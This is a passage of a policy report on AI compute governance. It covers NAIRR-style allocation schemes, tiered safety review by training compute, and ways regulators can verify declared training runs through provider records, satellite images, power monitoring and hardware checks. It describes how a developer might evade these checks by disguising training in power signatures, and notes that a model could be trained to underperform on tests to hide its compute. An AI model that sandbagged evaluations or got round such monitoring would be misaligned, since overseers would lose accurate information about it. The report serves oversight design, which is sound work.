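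A standard could have each country report three figures: the compute on its territory, the compute its companies own, and the compute its own researchers can use. Malaysia's first figure would be high, for example, but companies like Megaspeed rent capacity there to Chinese customers, so it would be a poor measure of the compute a Malaysian university can get.

### Companies and universities

Companies owned less than 40 per cent of the computing performance in Pilz and colleagues' dataset in 2019 and about 80 per cent by 2025. Over the same period, the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60 to about 15 per cent. The true public share is probably lower, because governments publish more about their machines than companies do. The gap is also widening, since the leading company clusters grew 2.7-fold a year and the leading public ones 1.9-fold.

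Ownership is concentrated among companies too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's estimates of chip purchases. They rent much of it to others, so the share they use themselves is smaller. But only a few companies would have to cooperate for a scheme to obtain large amounts of compute.

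*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time. About 85 per cent of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. Access also differs widely between universities. Four institutions hold about 74 per cent of the GPU capacity at Australian research institutions, according to *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025).

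Use of a compute scheme can remain concentrated even when the scheme is open to everyone. American national computing resources have served more than 2,000 institutions, but from 2014 to 2023 researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71 per cent of users and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. Allen and Taufer point to the time and staff needed to write proposals, which a professor with a heavy teaching load may not have.

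The evidence that more compute leads to better research is mixed. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that institutions with more computing power published more papers on large general-purpose models and received more citations, though the number of GPUs alone was a weaker predictor. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for papers at leading conferences on language processing. Neither result establishes the effect of granting compute, because successful groups also attract more of it. An allocation scheme with too little compute to meet demand could measure this effect by drawing lots among equally good proposals and comparing the winners with the losers a few years later.

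### How public schemes choose

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers and teachers time on public supercomputers, along with donated cloud time and credits for commercial models. It began as a pilot in 2024 and has supported over 800 research projects, according to the NSF, the US science agency that coordinates it. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules for access.

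Everyone on the project must work through an eligible organisation in the United States, though most resources do not require citizenship. Companies may qualify. The applicant writes at most three pages, at any time of year, and at least two reviewers read them. They judge six things:

- fit with the scheme's focus areas
- readiness to start
- technical feasibility
- need for the resources
- the team's experience
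- the estimate of the compute required

A committee with a member from every resource provider then matches the chosen projects to machines, and may reduce the amount of compute they receive. Successful applicants hear within three months. They must use the compute within 12 months, make their results openly available and report on progress.

None of the six criteria concerns the harm a project might do. The proposal has a place to list restrictions, such as export-controlled code or private health data, but not the risks of the finished model. NAIRR treats safety mainly as a subject of research. Its first call, quoted in the NAIRR Pilot's *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions*, gave priority to work on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, such as testing models or making them easier to interpret. In the 2026 rules, interpretability, security and trust share one of six focus areas with scientific discovery.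 However, whether a project studies safety does not show how carefully it will be carried out.

The criterion on experience works against wider access, because a team that has never had the compute will find it difficult to show that it has worked at a similar scale. Dahan and colleagues list failing to show this among the common pitfalls. NAIRR has since added start-up grants of up to three months on one machine. Applicants fill in an online form, and reviewers answer within two weeks. A standard could require every scheme to offer similar start-up grants.

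Other schemes differ mainly in how they treat requests of different sizes. ACCESS, the NSF's general programme for research computing, approves small requests quickly and decides large ones by competition. The EU's AI Factories, support centres attached to its public supercomputers, have a fast route for companies that need up to 50,000 GPU-hours and a separate call for larger requests. India subsidises up to 40 per cent of the price when start-ups, researchers and students rent chips from approved private providers, so users still need their own funds. German universities have no common rule. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) covers 87 academic clusters, of which ten serve only particular research groups and twelve require most applicants to submit a peer-reviewed proposal.

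A standard could let these schemes differ but require each to publish its criteria and, for each type of institution, the number of applications and refusals and the amount of compute granted and used. Anyone could then check whether a scheme that claims to widen access does so.

### What a grant can train

Schemes usually grant GPU-hours, which the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines as running time multiplied by the number of GPUs. The speed of the chip does not enter into it. In one of Dahan and colleagues' example requests, for a course, 150 students each need a GPU for ten hours a week over two weeks, or 3,000 GPU-hours. Half of an Nvidia A100, an older chip, is enough for each student. A whole A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second in 16-bit format, so at 40 per cent utilisation the grant amounts to

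3,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 1.56 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.40 = 6.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP

On H100s, the same number of GPU-hours would give more than six times as many operations. The table compares this grant and some larger amounts with the 4.06 × 10²⁵ operations that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

| Allocation | GPU-hours | FLOP at 40% utilisation | Share of Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course example, half an A100 per student | 3,000 | 6.7 × 10²⁰ | 0.0017% |
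| The same hours on H100s | 3,000 | 4.3 × 10²¹ | 0.011% |
| Four H100s for a year | 35,040 | 5.0 × 10²² | 0.12% |
| Voltage Park's donation to NAIRR | 1 million | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 3.5% |
| All H100-class chips listed by NAIRR, for a year | 11.9 million | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 42% |

Voltage Park, a cloud company, announced its donation in *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025). At the $2 an hour assumed earlier, the donation is worth $2 million. The last row covers 1,360 chips on five public machines, some of which also serve ACCESS users. Even if NAIRR had all these chips to itself and stopped every other project, it would need more than two years to train Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024. By contrast, xAI's Colossus cluster had 200,000 AI chips in March 2025.

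A researcher can do much more with a small grant by starting from a model that is already trained. The fine-tuning step that raised Tülu 405B's test scores took about 5 × 10²⁰ operations, slightly less than the course example, although a model that large would not fit in the memory of half an A100. Drafters should therefore have schemes record grants in FLOP as well as GPU-hours, and note which model, if any, each project starts from.

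### Stricter review for larger grants

In *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (June 2022), written before NAIRR opened, Heim and Anderljung proposed stricter safety conditions for applicants who request more compute. They treated compute as a rough guide to a model's possible impact, but a more reliable one than a project's stated purpose, because others can use the model for something else. For instance, a tool for discovering drugs can also help design toxic substances.

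Researchers with small grants would describe their plans, agree to a code of conduct, and face spot checks. Those with large projects would go through an extended review and agree on rules for publication. They might also need an outside audit, or a test period in which a few dozen researchers look for flaws for a reward.

An allocation scheme already reviews proposals and controls the machines, so it could impose such conditions without a new law. It could also stop a project that breaks the conditions, whereas a regulator may first have to find out that the project exists.

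In *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues recommended the same approach for the UK's AI Research Resource. They criticised the government's review for giving the risks of compute-intensive AI one short paragraph and no practical recommendations. The question has since become more pressing. The resource's largest machine, Isambard-AI, has 5,448 H100-class chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, it could take 54 days to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

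Neither proposal says where the tiers should begin. Heim and Anderljung suggest a fraction of the compute used for the most advanced models. Such a limit would rise as the largest runs grow, with the drawbacks of automatic thresholds described earlier. Schemes could instead borrow the two European thresholds:

| Compute granted | H100-hours at 40% utilisation | Possible conditions |
|---|---|---|
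| Below 10²³ FLOP | Up to 70,000 | Stated purpose, code of conduct, spot checks |
| 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP | 70,000 to 7 million | Also a risk assessment and a publication plan |
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Over 7 million | Also an outside audit and tests before release |

Almost all academic work would be in the lowest tier, which keeps the burden light. NAIRR does not limit how many requests a researcher can make, so the scheme would have to add up all the grants used for one model, including those from other schemes.

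The lowest tier would also contain some risky work, such as training narrow biological models or removing the safety features from Llama 2 Chat. Heim and Anderljung partly allow for this by proposing different thresholds for different fields and stricter rules for uses such as health care. The scheme could cover more cases by asking every applicant whether the project will train on data about pathogens, weaken a model's safeguards, or let a model act on live computer systems. If any answer is "yes", even a small request would go to a reviewer with the relevant expertise.

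NAIRR's requirement that results be open needs an exception as well. The requirement prevents companies from using public compute to build private products, but a team that unexpectedly trained a dangerous model should not have to publish the weights. The rule could let the team publish its methods and findings while the scheme hosts the model and controls who uses it. Heim and Anderljung suggested that NAIRR offer this hosting and let researchers spend their grants on models that others run.

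For many studies, access to an existing model is more useful than a computing cluster. Heim and Anderljung estimate that a study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3 needed less than $100 of compute, while training a leading language model at the time cost millions. NAIRR now lists model services from OpenAI and Anthropic among its resources, which fulfills part of their recommendation. But researchers who depend on a company's service can study only what the company lets them see.

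### Sharing compute between countries

National schemes do little for countries that lack the chips or money to start them. To help such countries, the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI recommended a global fund in its 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, that would pay for shared computing resources, among other things. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres set a target of $3 billion for the fund. The summit's declaration took note of a voluntary Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which is meant to widen access to basic AI resources but does not require any country to contribute chips or money.

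The $3 billion fund that Guterres wants could buy 1.5 billion H100-hours at $2 each, equivalent to about 170,000 chips running for a year. That is fewer chips than Colossus had in March 2025, and the fund is also meant to pay for skills and data, so it could not give every country a leading model of its own. For about $700 million a year, it could give 10,000 researchers four H100s each, as many GPUs as the typical academic in the 2024 survey could use.

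Governments have mostly funded compute at home. India approved a national AI programme worth about 104 billion rupees, or roughly $1.2 billion, in 2024, with compute as its largest item. Bruch (2026) reports that the NSF is spending $35 million over five years on a centre to run NAIRR, but that money pays for coordination and support, not a large new cluster. The EU's public supercomputers come closest to international sharing, because researchers in one participating country can apply for time on a machine in another.

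A standard for a shared pool of compute would have to specify how to divide it. Equal shares for each country would favour small states, while shares proportional to population would send much of the pool to India and China. Shares based on scientific merit alone would probably reproduce the concentration that Allen and Taufer found within the United States. One compromise would reserve part of the pool for countries without training hardware and let everyone compete for the rest. The size of the reserved part is a political choice that a standards body could record but has no authority to make.

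Some proposals would share compute only among allies. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that democracies should build AI infrastructure together because they have "a narrow window to pull ahead". A coalition is easier to organise than a UN fund, since its members trust each other more and have more money. But it would leave out China and could leave out many of the countries with the least compute.

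### Wider access and dangerous use

The best argument for wider access to compute is that people other than their developers should be able to check the most powerful models. Academics have traditionally done much of this work, but their share of large machine-learning models fell from about 65 per cent in 2012 to 10 per cent in 2023, according to figures that Pilz and colleagues cite. A scientist who has never trained a large model is less likely to notice what a company's report leaves out. Wider distribution would also help with enforcement, since a government can inspect a data centre on its own territory but has little power over one abroad.

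Supporters of restriction can reply that compute is the last point where anyone can intervene. A scheme can refuse chips to a careless team, but nobody can recall a model once the team has published the weights. Each additional organisation able to train a very powerful model could also make a mistake or have its weights stolen.

These arguments mostly concern different amounts of compute. Four H100s running for a year perform 5 × 10²² operations, 1/200 of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A fund could give thousands of researchers that much compute without enabling any run near the threshold, as long as they could not pool their grants. One standard could therefore guarantee easy access to small amounts, except for research on the few sensitive subjects on the list of questions, and require strict review for large amounts.

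The conflict is harder to avoid when a country wants to train a leading model itself. Its government may reasonably distrust foreign models for schools or public services, and a high threshold would put such a project under the strictest review. A fair standard would apply the same review to established laboratories. If Meta could train a model using 4 × 10²⁵ operations without outside approval while a publicly funded team in Kenya had to pass an audit, the standard would protect the lead of those who already have chips.

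A standard also cannot reconcile wider access with restrictions based on nationality. The US remote-access rule of November 2026 also requires a licence for advanced AI chips shipped to Brazil and four countries in South-East Asia, to limit diversion to China. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments monthly, according to ChinaTalk. An American cloud company can thus bring chips into Brazil without a licence, but a supplier needs one to sell them to a Brazilian university. In a safety review, both buyers would answer the same questions about what they intend to train.

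Remote access partly reduces the risk of misuse, because the host keeps the chips and can end a session if a user breaks the rules. But the host could also withdraw access for its own reasons. In January 2026 Dahan and colleagues listed the cloud offerings of Nvidia, Amazon and Google to NAIRR as "on pause". A country that depended on such offers could lose its compute halfway through a project. An agreement to share compute could therefore include the clause "The provider shall give at least 90 days' notice before withdrawing granted compute, unless it has documented evidence of misuse."

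## Checking that reported compute is true

The operators of an allocation scheme know how many GPU-hours they grant because they control the machines, but a regulator usually has to rely on what the developer reports. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the EU, the United States and the UK had all relied on companies' self-reported figures. None of them had an independent technical way to check the figures.

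A developer can mislead a regulator by declaring too low a figure for a run or by not declaring the run at all. An assessor needs better records of a declared run to correct a false figure. A hidden run can be discovered only if someone finds chips or a model that nobody reported.

### Comparing two counts of one run

If developers report training compute by both counting methods, as Erben and colleagues propose, the regulator can check one total against the other. Suppose a developer uses the parameter method and declares 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Its records also show that it used 10,000 H100s for 60 days. At 40 per cent utilisation, that gives

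10,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.40 × 60 days × 86,400 seconds = 2.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The second figure is 2.3 times the first, which is well outside the 30 per cent margin that the European Commission allows. According to Erben and colleagues, honest estimates by the two methods can differ by up to a factor of 2, while a difference of more than a factor of 10 would be evidence of non-compliance. A factor of 2.3 does not prove non-compliance by itself, but the assessor has to ask for an explanation.

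Low utilisation alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because it would have to be below 18 per cent for the two figures to match. Even at 20 per cent, the bottom of the usual range, the chips would have performed 1.03 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly more than the threshold. The assessor should also consider the other explanations in the table.

| Innocent explanation | Suspect version | Evidence that could settle it |
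|---|---|---|
| Failures left the chips idle for more than half the time | The developer invented or exaggerated the failures | Error logs, power readings |
| The run took 26 days, and experiments took the other 34 | The "experiments" trained the final model, or a second model that nobody declared | List of jobs, saved checkpoints |
| Reinforcement learning ran at very low utilisation | The developer left this stage out of its total | Utilisation and token counts for each stage |
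| The chips spent part of the time answering users' questions | The developer relabelled training as inference | Network traffic, customer usage records |
| The developer misread the rule on synthetic data | It left the data out to stay below the threshold | List of all stages, with the reason for each omission |
| The short formula missed the cost of long training texts | The developer understated the number of parameters or tokens | The model's design, data-loading logs |

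Several explanations can be true at once. If failures took 10 days and experiments 20, the remaining 30 days at 40 per cent utilisation would still give 1.03 × 10²⁵ operations. The assessor should therefore recalculate the total after each correction rather than accept the first plausible explanation.

A tenfold difference is too large to be the only trigger for an investigation. A developer could perform 8 × 10²⁵ operations and declare 9 × 10²⁴ without triggering one. A standard could instead require the developer to explain any difference between the two counts that exceeds a factor of 2 or that places them on opposite sides of a threshold. The second condition matters because even a small difference can determine which duties apply.

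Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the two counts would not expose outright fraud, since the developer supplies the inputs for both. A developer could lie about both its training tokens and its chip-hours.

Electricity use provides a third estimate of compute. At the earlier figure of 1.25 kilowatts per chip, the cluster would use about 18 gigawatt-hours in 60 days, excluding cooling. It would use about 8 gigawatt-hours in 26 days, which is long enough for 9 × 10²⁴ operations. Readings from the site's meter could distinguish the two runs and help test a claim that the chips were idle. An assessor should accept only metered readings, because an energy figure the developer estimated from a false compute total will agree with that total.

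### Records from the compute provider

If the developer rents its chips, the provider has records that the developer did not write. In the example, the provider would have billed 14.4 million chip-hours, worth about $29 million at $2 an hour. The regulator can convert these hours into operations, but the result is only an upper limit on the size of the run, because the developer may have used some of the time for other work.

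The provider's records also give clues about the type of work. If a customer uses thousands of chips on a fast network for weeks, it is probably training a large model. Software classifiers can refine this judgement by analysing power use, network traffic and chip activity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that such classifiers recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. However, nobody had systematically tested them on customers who disguise their work.

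*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes a routine for collecting these records. Cloud providers would link allocation logs and bills to a unique identifier for each customer, then report each customer's total operations twice a year to the US export-control agency or an accredited auditor. The proposal is for enforcing export rules, but a safety regulator could use the same reports. If a 60-day run began on the first day of a reporting period, however, the regulator would learn of it about four months after the run ended, so the reports could confirm a developer's figures but could not replace notice before training.

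Jurisdiction is a harder problem because about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need other governments' cooperation to compel most providers to report. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary alternative in which developers ask their providers for the records and submit them as proof. Honest developers have good reason to agree, and a regulator could look more closely at any that refuse.

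Provider records are much weaker evidence when the provider and the developer are the same company. In that case, an outside auditor has to visit the site, count the chips, compare serial numbers with invoices and examine logs for a sample of days. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as possible now, although it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It also describes a four-level scale of audit assurance. The highest level, meant to detect active deception, includes short-notice inspections and destructive tests on samples of hardware. The researchers who proposed the scale do not consider that level feasible yet.

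In the example, the European Commission may be able to hold the developer to the stricter duties without proving fraud. It could do this by designating the model as posing systemic risk, even if nobody established what happened during the disputed 34 days.

### Finding chips that nobody reported

These checks only help if the regulator knows about the run. The search for an undeclared run usually starts with the hardware. Erben and colleagues suggest mapping large clusters and their owners, using company announcements, mandatory reports and chip sellers' records. A company that owns a large cluster but has declared no large model would be an obvious one to question.

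*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and divides enforcement into three tasks: controlling the chips in monitored sites, tracking new chips, and finding hidden existing chips. It concludes that as the compute threshold for a violation falls, the search for hidden chips fails first. Monitoring works chip by chip and tracking can start at the factory, so both remain possible at low thresholds. But hidden chips can then be in smaller sites, which look more like ordinary buildings, and there are far more buildings to check.

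Their figures, which come from Epoch AI, show that it is easier to trace the owners of chips than their sites. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them, but had located the sites of only 15 per cent. Another 1.1 million chips were in China. The remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. If these were all as fast as H100s, they could form about 2,000 clusters of 1,600 chips, each able to reach the EU's threshold in six months. Most of these chips are probably in legitimate use, but a regulator could not tell which ones.

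Trade statistics can reveal chips that sellers' records miss. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference is consistent with large-scale smuggling, but it doesn't show who has the chips now or what they run on them.

Estimates for a whole country are very rough. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts the chips that China bought, made, smuggled or rented abroad, and estimates a total equivalent to about 2.8 million H100s. A colleague's independent estimate, based on how much compute Chinese AI models need, was nearly the same. But ChinaTalk is confident in the figure only to within an order of magnitude, mainly because smuggling and remote access are hard to measure.

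If every new chip were registered when it left the factory, inspectors would have to search only for chips sold before the register began. Starting the register soon, rather than several chip generations from now, would leave fewer unrecorded chips to find.

### Estimates from satellite images and power equipment

Epoch AI maintains the most detailed public map of large AI data centres. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its analysts find sites through news reports, permits and satellite images. They recognise an AI data centre by its outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and electrical substation. They then count and measure the cooling units, estimate how much heat these can remove, and use that to work out how much power the computers can draw. To convert power into compute, they need to know which chips are inside. If nobody has disclosed this, they infer it from the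 owner's chip purchases.

In November 2026, Epoch AI used this method to compare Huawei's data centre in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, China, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Horinger at 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. The cooling equipment on four buildings could handle 286 megawatts, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish news report. Epoch AI checked this against the capacity of the substation (304 megawatts) and the backup generators (230 megawatts).

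Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* explains how analysts judged from images that only three of the site's four buildings were in operation. They looked at details such as cars parked outside and coloured blurs on the cooling fans, which indicate movement. They estimate that the site has 170 megawatts of power for computers and the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. The estimate also assumes that about 76 per cent of the racks are in use, a figure reported for the surrounding district, so a false local report would distort it.

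The comparison also shows why power is a poor substitute for a chip count. Epoch AI's *data centers* now lists Colossus 2 at 1,246 megawatts and the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s, which lowers Horinger's share of the compute from 7 to 5.5 per cent.

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Horinger as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power for computers | 170 MW | 1,246 MW | 14% |
| Compute, in H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,475,000 | 5.5% |
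| Power per H100-equivalent | 2.1 kW | 0.84 kW | |

The Huawei chips at Horinger need about two and a half times as much power as Colossus 2's chips for the same computing capacity. An inspector who knew only Horinger's power and assumed it had the same chips as Colossus 2 would estimate about 200,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000.

Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Errors can be larger when analysts misidentify cooling equipment. They once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Some of Amazon's data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

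These estimates are good enough to expose large exaggerations. In January 2026 Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1 gigawatt, but satellite images showed cooling for only about 350 megawatts, according to ITC.ua's *Илон Маск снова преувеличил* (2026). In April 2025 the company Khazna announced that the steel structures of a new data centre in the United Arab Emirates were complete. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that the foundations were still unfinished that month and that the steel was nearing completion only around August.

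Both companies overstated their progress, presumably to impress investors and customers. A developer that wants to avoid safety duties would understate its capacity, and might hide equipment that Khazna and Musk had reason to display. Accuracy at sites that owners want to show off is therefore weak evidence of accuracy at sites that owners want to hide.

Small data centres are also harder to detect by satellite. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s, but Epoch AI warns that it may miss many sites below 100 megawatts. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images better for following construction at a known address than for finding unknown data centres. The next table compares these limits with the compute thresholds, assuming 40 per cent utilisation.

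| Cluster | Power before cooling | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 H100s | 2 MW | 6 months | 5 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 12.5 MW | 29 days | 10 months |
| 16,000 H100s | 20 MW | 18 days | 6 months |
| 80,000 H100s | 100 MW | 4 days | 5 weeks |

A cluster far too small for satellites to detect can reach the EU's threshold in six months. For the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the smallest practical cluster draws about 20 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten would expect satellites to find a cluster of that size, but Epoch AI might not. Developers can also split a training run across several sites. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, though it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the largest runs.

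Even a perfect estimate of a site's capacity does not show who uses it or for what purpose. If Horinger's chips trained models as fast as 81,000 H100s, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks, but they could instead run all year answering users' questions. Epoch AI covers about 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent, and often doesn't know which company rents the chips.

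### Clues from test scores and employees

Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator could also estimate a finished model's training compute from its scores on standard tests. Models pre-trained with more compute tend to predict text better, and how well a model predicts text is related to its scores. The method needs no confidential information, so a regulator could use it for spot checks on models that are supposedly well below a threshold.

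Estimates of compute based on test scores can be badly wrong, because good data and algorithms also raise scores. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a developer whose methods are a year ahead of its rivals' will appear to have used three times as much compute as it did. A small model that learnt from a larger one will also seem to have taken more compute than its developer counted. High scores are therefore a reason to request records, but not evidence of a false report. A developer can also hide compute by training a model to do badly on the tests, and the method misses any model that a company keeps to itself.

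Employees may know about such models. Engineers can tell a regulator which runs labelled as experiments were part of the main run, and a provider's staff may notice that several customers are the same company. The AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act. Erben and colleagues recommend secure, anonymous channels and leave open whether existing law is enough.

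Regulators cannot rely on a whistleblower coming forward, and one person may see only a small part of a project. Small sites also employ fewer people who could report them. But a whistleblower may be able to explain what a run was for, which satellite images and electricity bills cannot show. A standard could require developers and providers to tell staff how to contact the regulator directly, and forbid contracts that stop them from doing so.

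### Hardware checks that work now and those still in research

Ideally, an inspector would read the number of operations from the chips themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sorts 20 hardware-related methods by readiness. The table covers the methods most useful for checking compute.

| Readiness in April 2026 | Methods |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Provider records, recognising training on cooperative customers' machines, rough power monitoring, physical inspection |
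| Needs engineering work | Checking a chip's location by software, chip registers, recognising training that customers try to disguise |
| Needs research | Secure counters on chips, cryptographic proof of training, secure reports on the work of a whole cluster |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only after several parties give cryptographic approval |

Of the new methods, location checks are the closest to being ready for use. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. By one estimate in the paper, a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. Location checks would help find smuggled chips but wouldn't show what the chips compute.

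The H100 has counters for operations, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's control software. A secure version would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely. If work had begun in April 2026, inspectors could rely on such counters between late 2031 and 2034.

For cryptographic proof of training, the developer would record a digital fingerprint of each checkpoint. An inspector could later repeat a few segments of the run and check that they lead from one checkpoint to the next. This would test the declared figure directly, but researchers have not yet developed a version that is both efficient and provably secure. Secure reports from chips are also limited. The version on the H100 did not support work shared among many chips, which every large training run requires.

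Power monitoring has advanced most since April, when no one had published a measurement of how often it raises false alarms. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated the power use of a whole data centre. Chips in a conventional training run repeat the same steps together, so their power use rises and falls in a rhythm. The researchers' software follows this rhythm even when it drifts. It detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, and needed only a meter that takes two readings a second.

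They also tried eight ways to hide training, and the only one that worked was varying the amount of work in each step to an extreme degree. In its strongest form, this method hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the software still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs. In small-scale training, the method also required 93 to 267 per cent more compute to reach the same result. A developer hiding a run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations might therefore need 4 to 7 × 10²⁵, and would have to obtain the extra chip-hours without attracting attention.

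In a second study, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a sensor outside the chip to record 23.4 hours of a real GPU's electric current. He trained software on these recordings to recognise the permitted work, inference and idling. The software flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When an operator alternated training with permitted work, the software detected all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds.

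It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but if 10,000 separately monitored chips behaved the same way, inspectors would receive more than 1,000 false alarms an hour. The method also depends on an honest initial recording of permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the software learns to accept training and may raise no alarm later. An inspector would therefore have to control the machines during the recording.

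Both methods distinguish training from other work, but neither gives a total of operations. In the example of the 10,000 H100s, they could confirm that the cluster was training on a given day, but not which model it was training. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on the compute that could be hidden given a recording of power draw, but leaves open how tight a limit such measurements can set. Another proposal, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), would record the data entering and leaving a cluster so that inspectors could check it later, but so far it is only a schematic design.

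Drafters of a standard do not have to wait for tamper-proof equipment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends aiming for tamper-evident devices, which may fail against a determined government but leave traces of interference. For companies, the devices only need to make cheating cost more than complying. Drafters could require sealed power meters in large clusters now and leave room for secure counters later.

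### Who could certify compliance

Someone has to examine this evidence and take responsibility for the conclusion. Standards bodies call this conformity assessment, and the developer, a customer or an independent certifier can carry it out. ISO/IEC 42006 already sets requirements for organisations that audit and certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems.

A certificate under 42001 shows that a certifier found the company's policies, roles and routines met the standard. It may also mean that the company keeps a record of its computing resources, though a company can leave that control out if it justifies doing so. The certificate does not show that the figures in the record are correct, that the record includes every training run, or that any particular run was safe. The developer that declared 9 × 10²⁴ operations could hold a valid certificate whether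 or not it reported that figure honestly.

The certificate still has some value as a starting point. A company with a working management system should be able to say who approved a run, where the logs are and who can change them. An assessor looking for the missing 34 days will make faster progress there than at a company without such a system. But auditing a management system and checking compute take different skills, and someone qualified to audit a hospital's AI policies may never have read a training cluster's logs.

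A certificate for the compute figure itself would need its own assessment scheme, with rules on evidence, permitted error, the assessor's qualifications and the grounds for withdrawal. ISO/IEC 42007 is meant to give general guidance on designing such schemes for AI systems, but it was still a draft in June 2026, according to ISO. Its title refers to AI systems, so anyone designing a scheme for training runs would probably have to adapt it.

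Illinois will be the first US state to require outside audits. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that large developers of advanced AI will need an independent audit every year from 2028. These audits could provide a legal reason to check compute figures if auditors look at provider records and power readings as well as the developer's own documents. An annual audit would usually come after a run has finished, so it could correct a false report but not prevent the run.

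A standard could require certificates to distinguish compute figures checked against independent records from those checked only for consistency. For example, it could say, "The assessor shall state whether the declared compute is within 30 per cent of an estimate based on records that the developer did not produce." If there are no such records, as may happen when a developer owns its chips and meters, the assessor would have to say so and could certify only that the developer's figures are consistent.

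## Choosing a standards body and getting the standard adopted

An assessor can certify a compute figure only against a published standard, so some organisation has to write one and persuade others to use it. ISO and IEC are the obvious candidates because their joint AI committee already publishes most of the relevant documents. But they take years to produce a standard, and other forums have better access to the leading laboratories or a more direct way to get a standard into law.

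### From proposal to publication at ISO and IEC

Countries belong to ISO and IEC through their national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany. In each committee, some national bodies are participating members and others are observers. Participating members have to vote and can send experts. Under ISO/IEC's procedural rules (2026), an international standard goes through six stages.

| Stage | Who decides | What approval takes | Fixed time |
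|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating members | Two-thirds of the votes, and experts from at least five countries that voted in favour (four in small committees) | 12 weeks |
| Preparatory | Experts in a working group | Agreement on a working draft | None |
| Committee | The chair, after members and observers comment | Consensus | At least 8 weeks for each draft |
| Enquiry | All national bodies | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 12 weeks |
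| Approval | All national bodies | The same as at the enquiry stage | 6 weeks |
| Publication | The central office | Correction of errors | Up to 6 weeks |

With a single committee draft, the fixed periods add up to 44 weeks. The rest of the time goes into drafting and resolving comments. ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, although an international standard can get one extension of up to a year.

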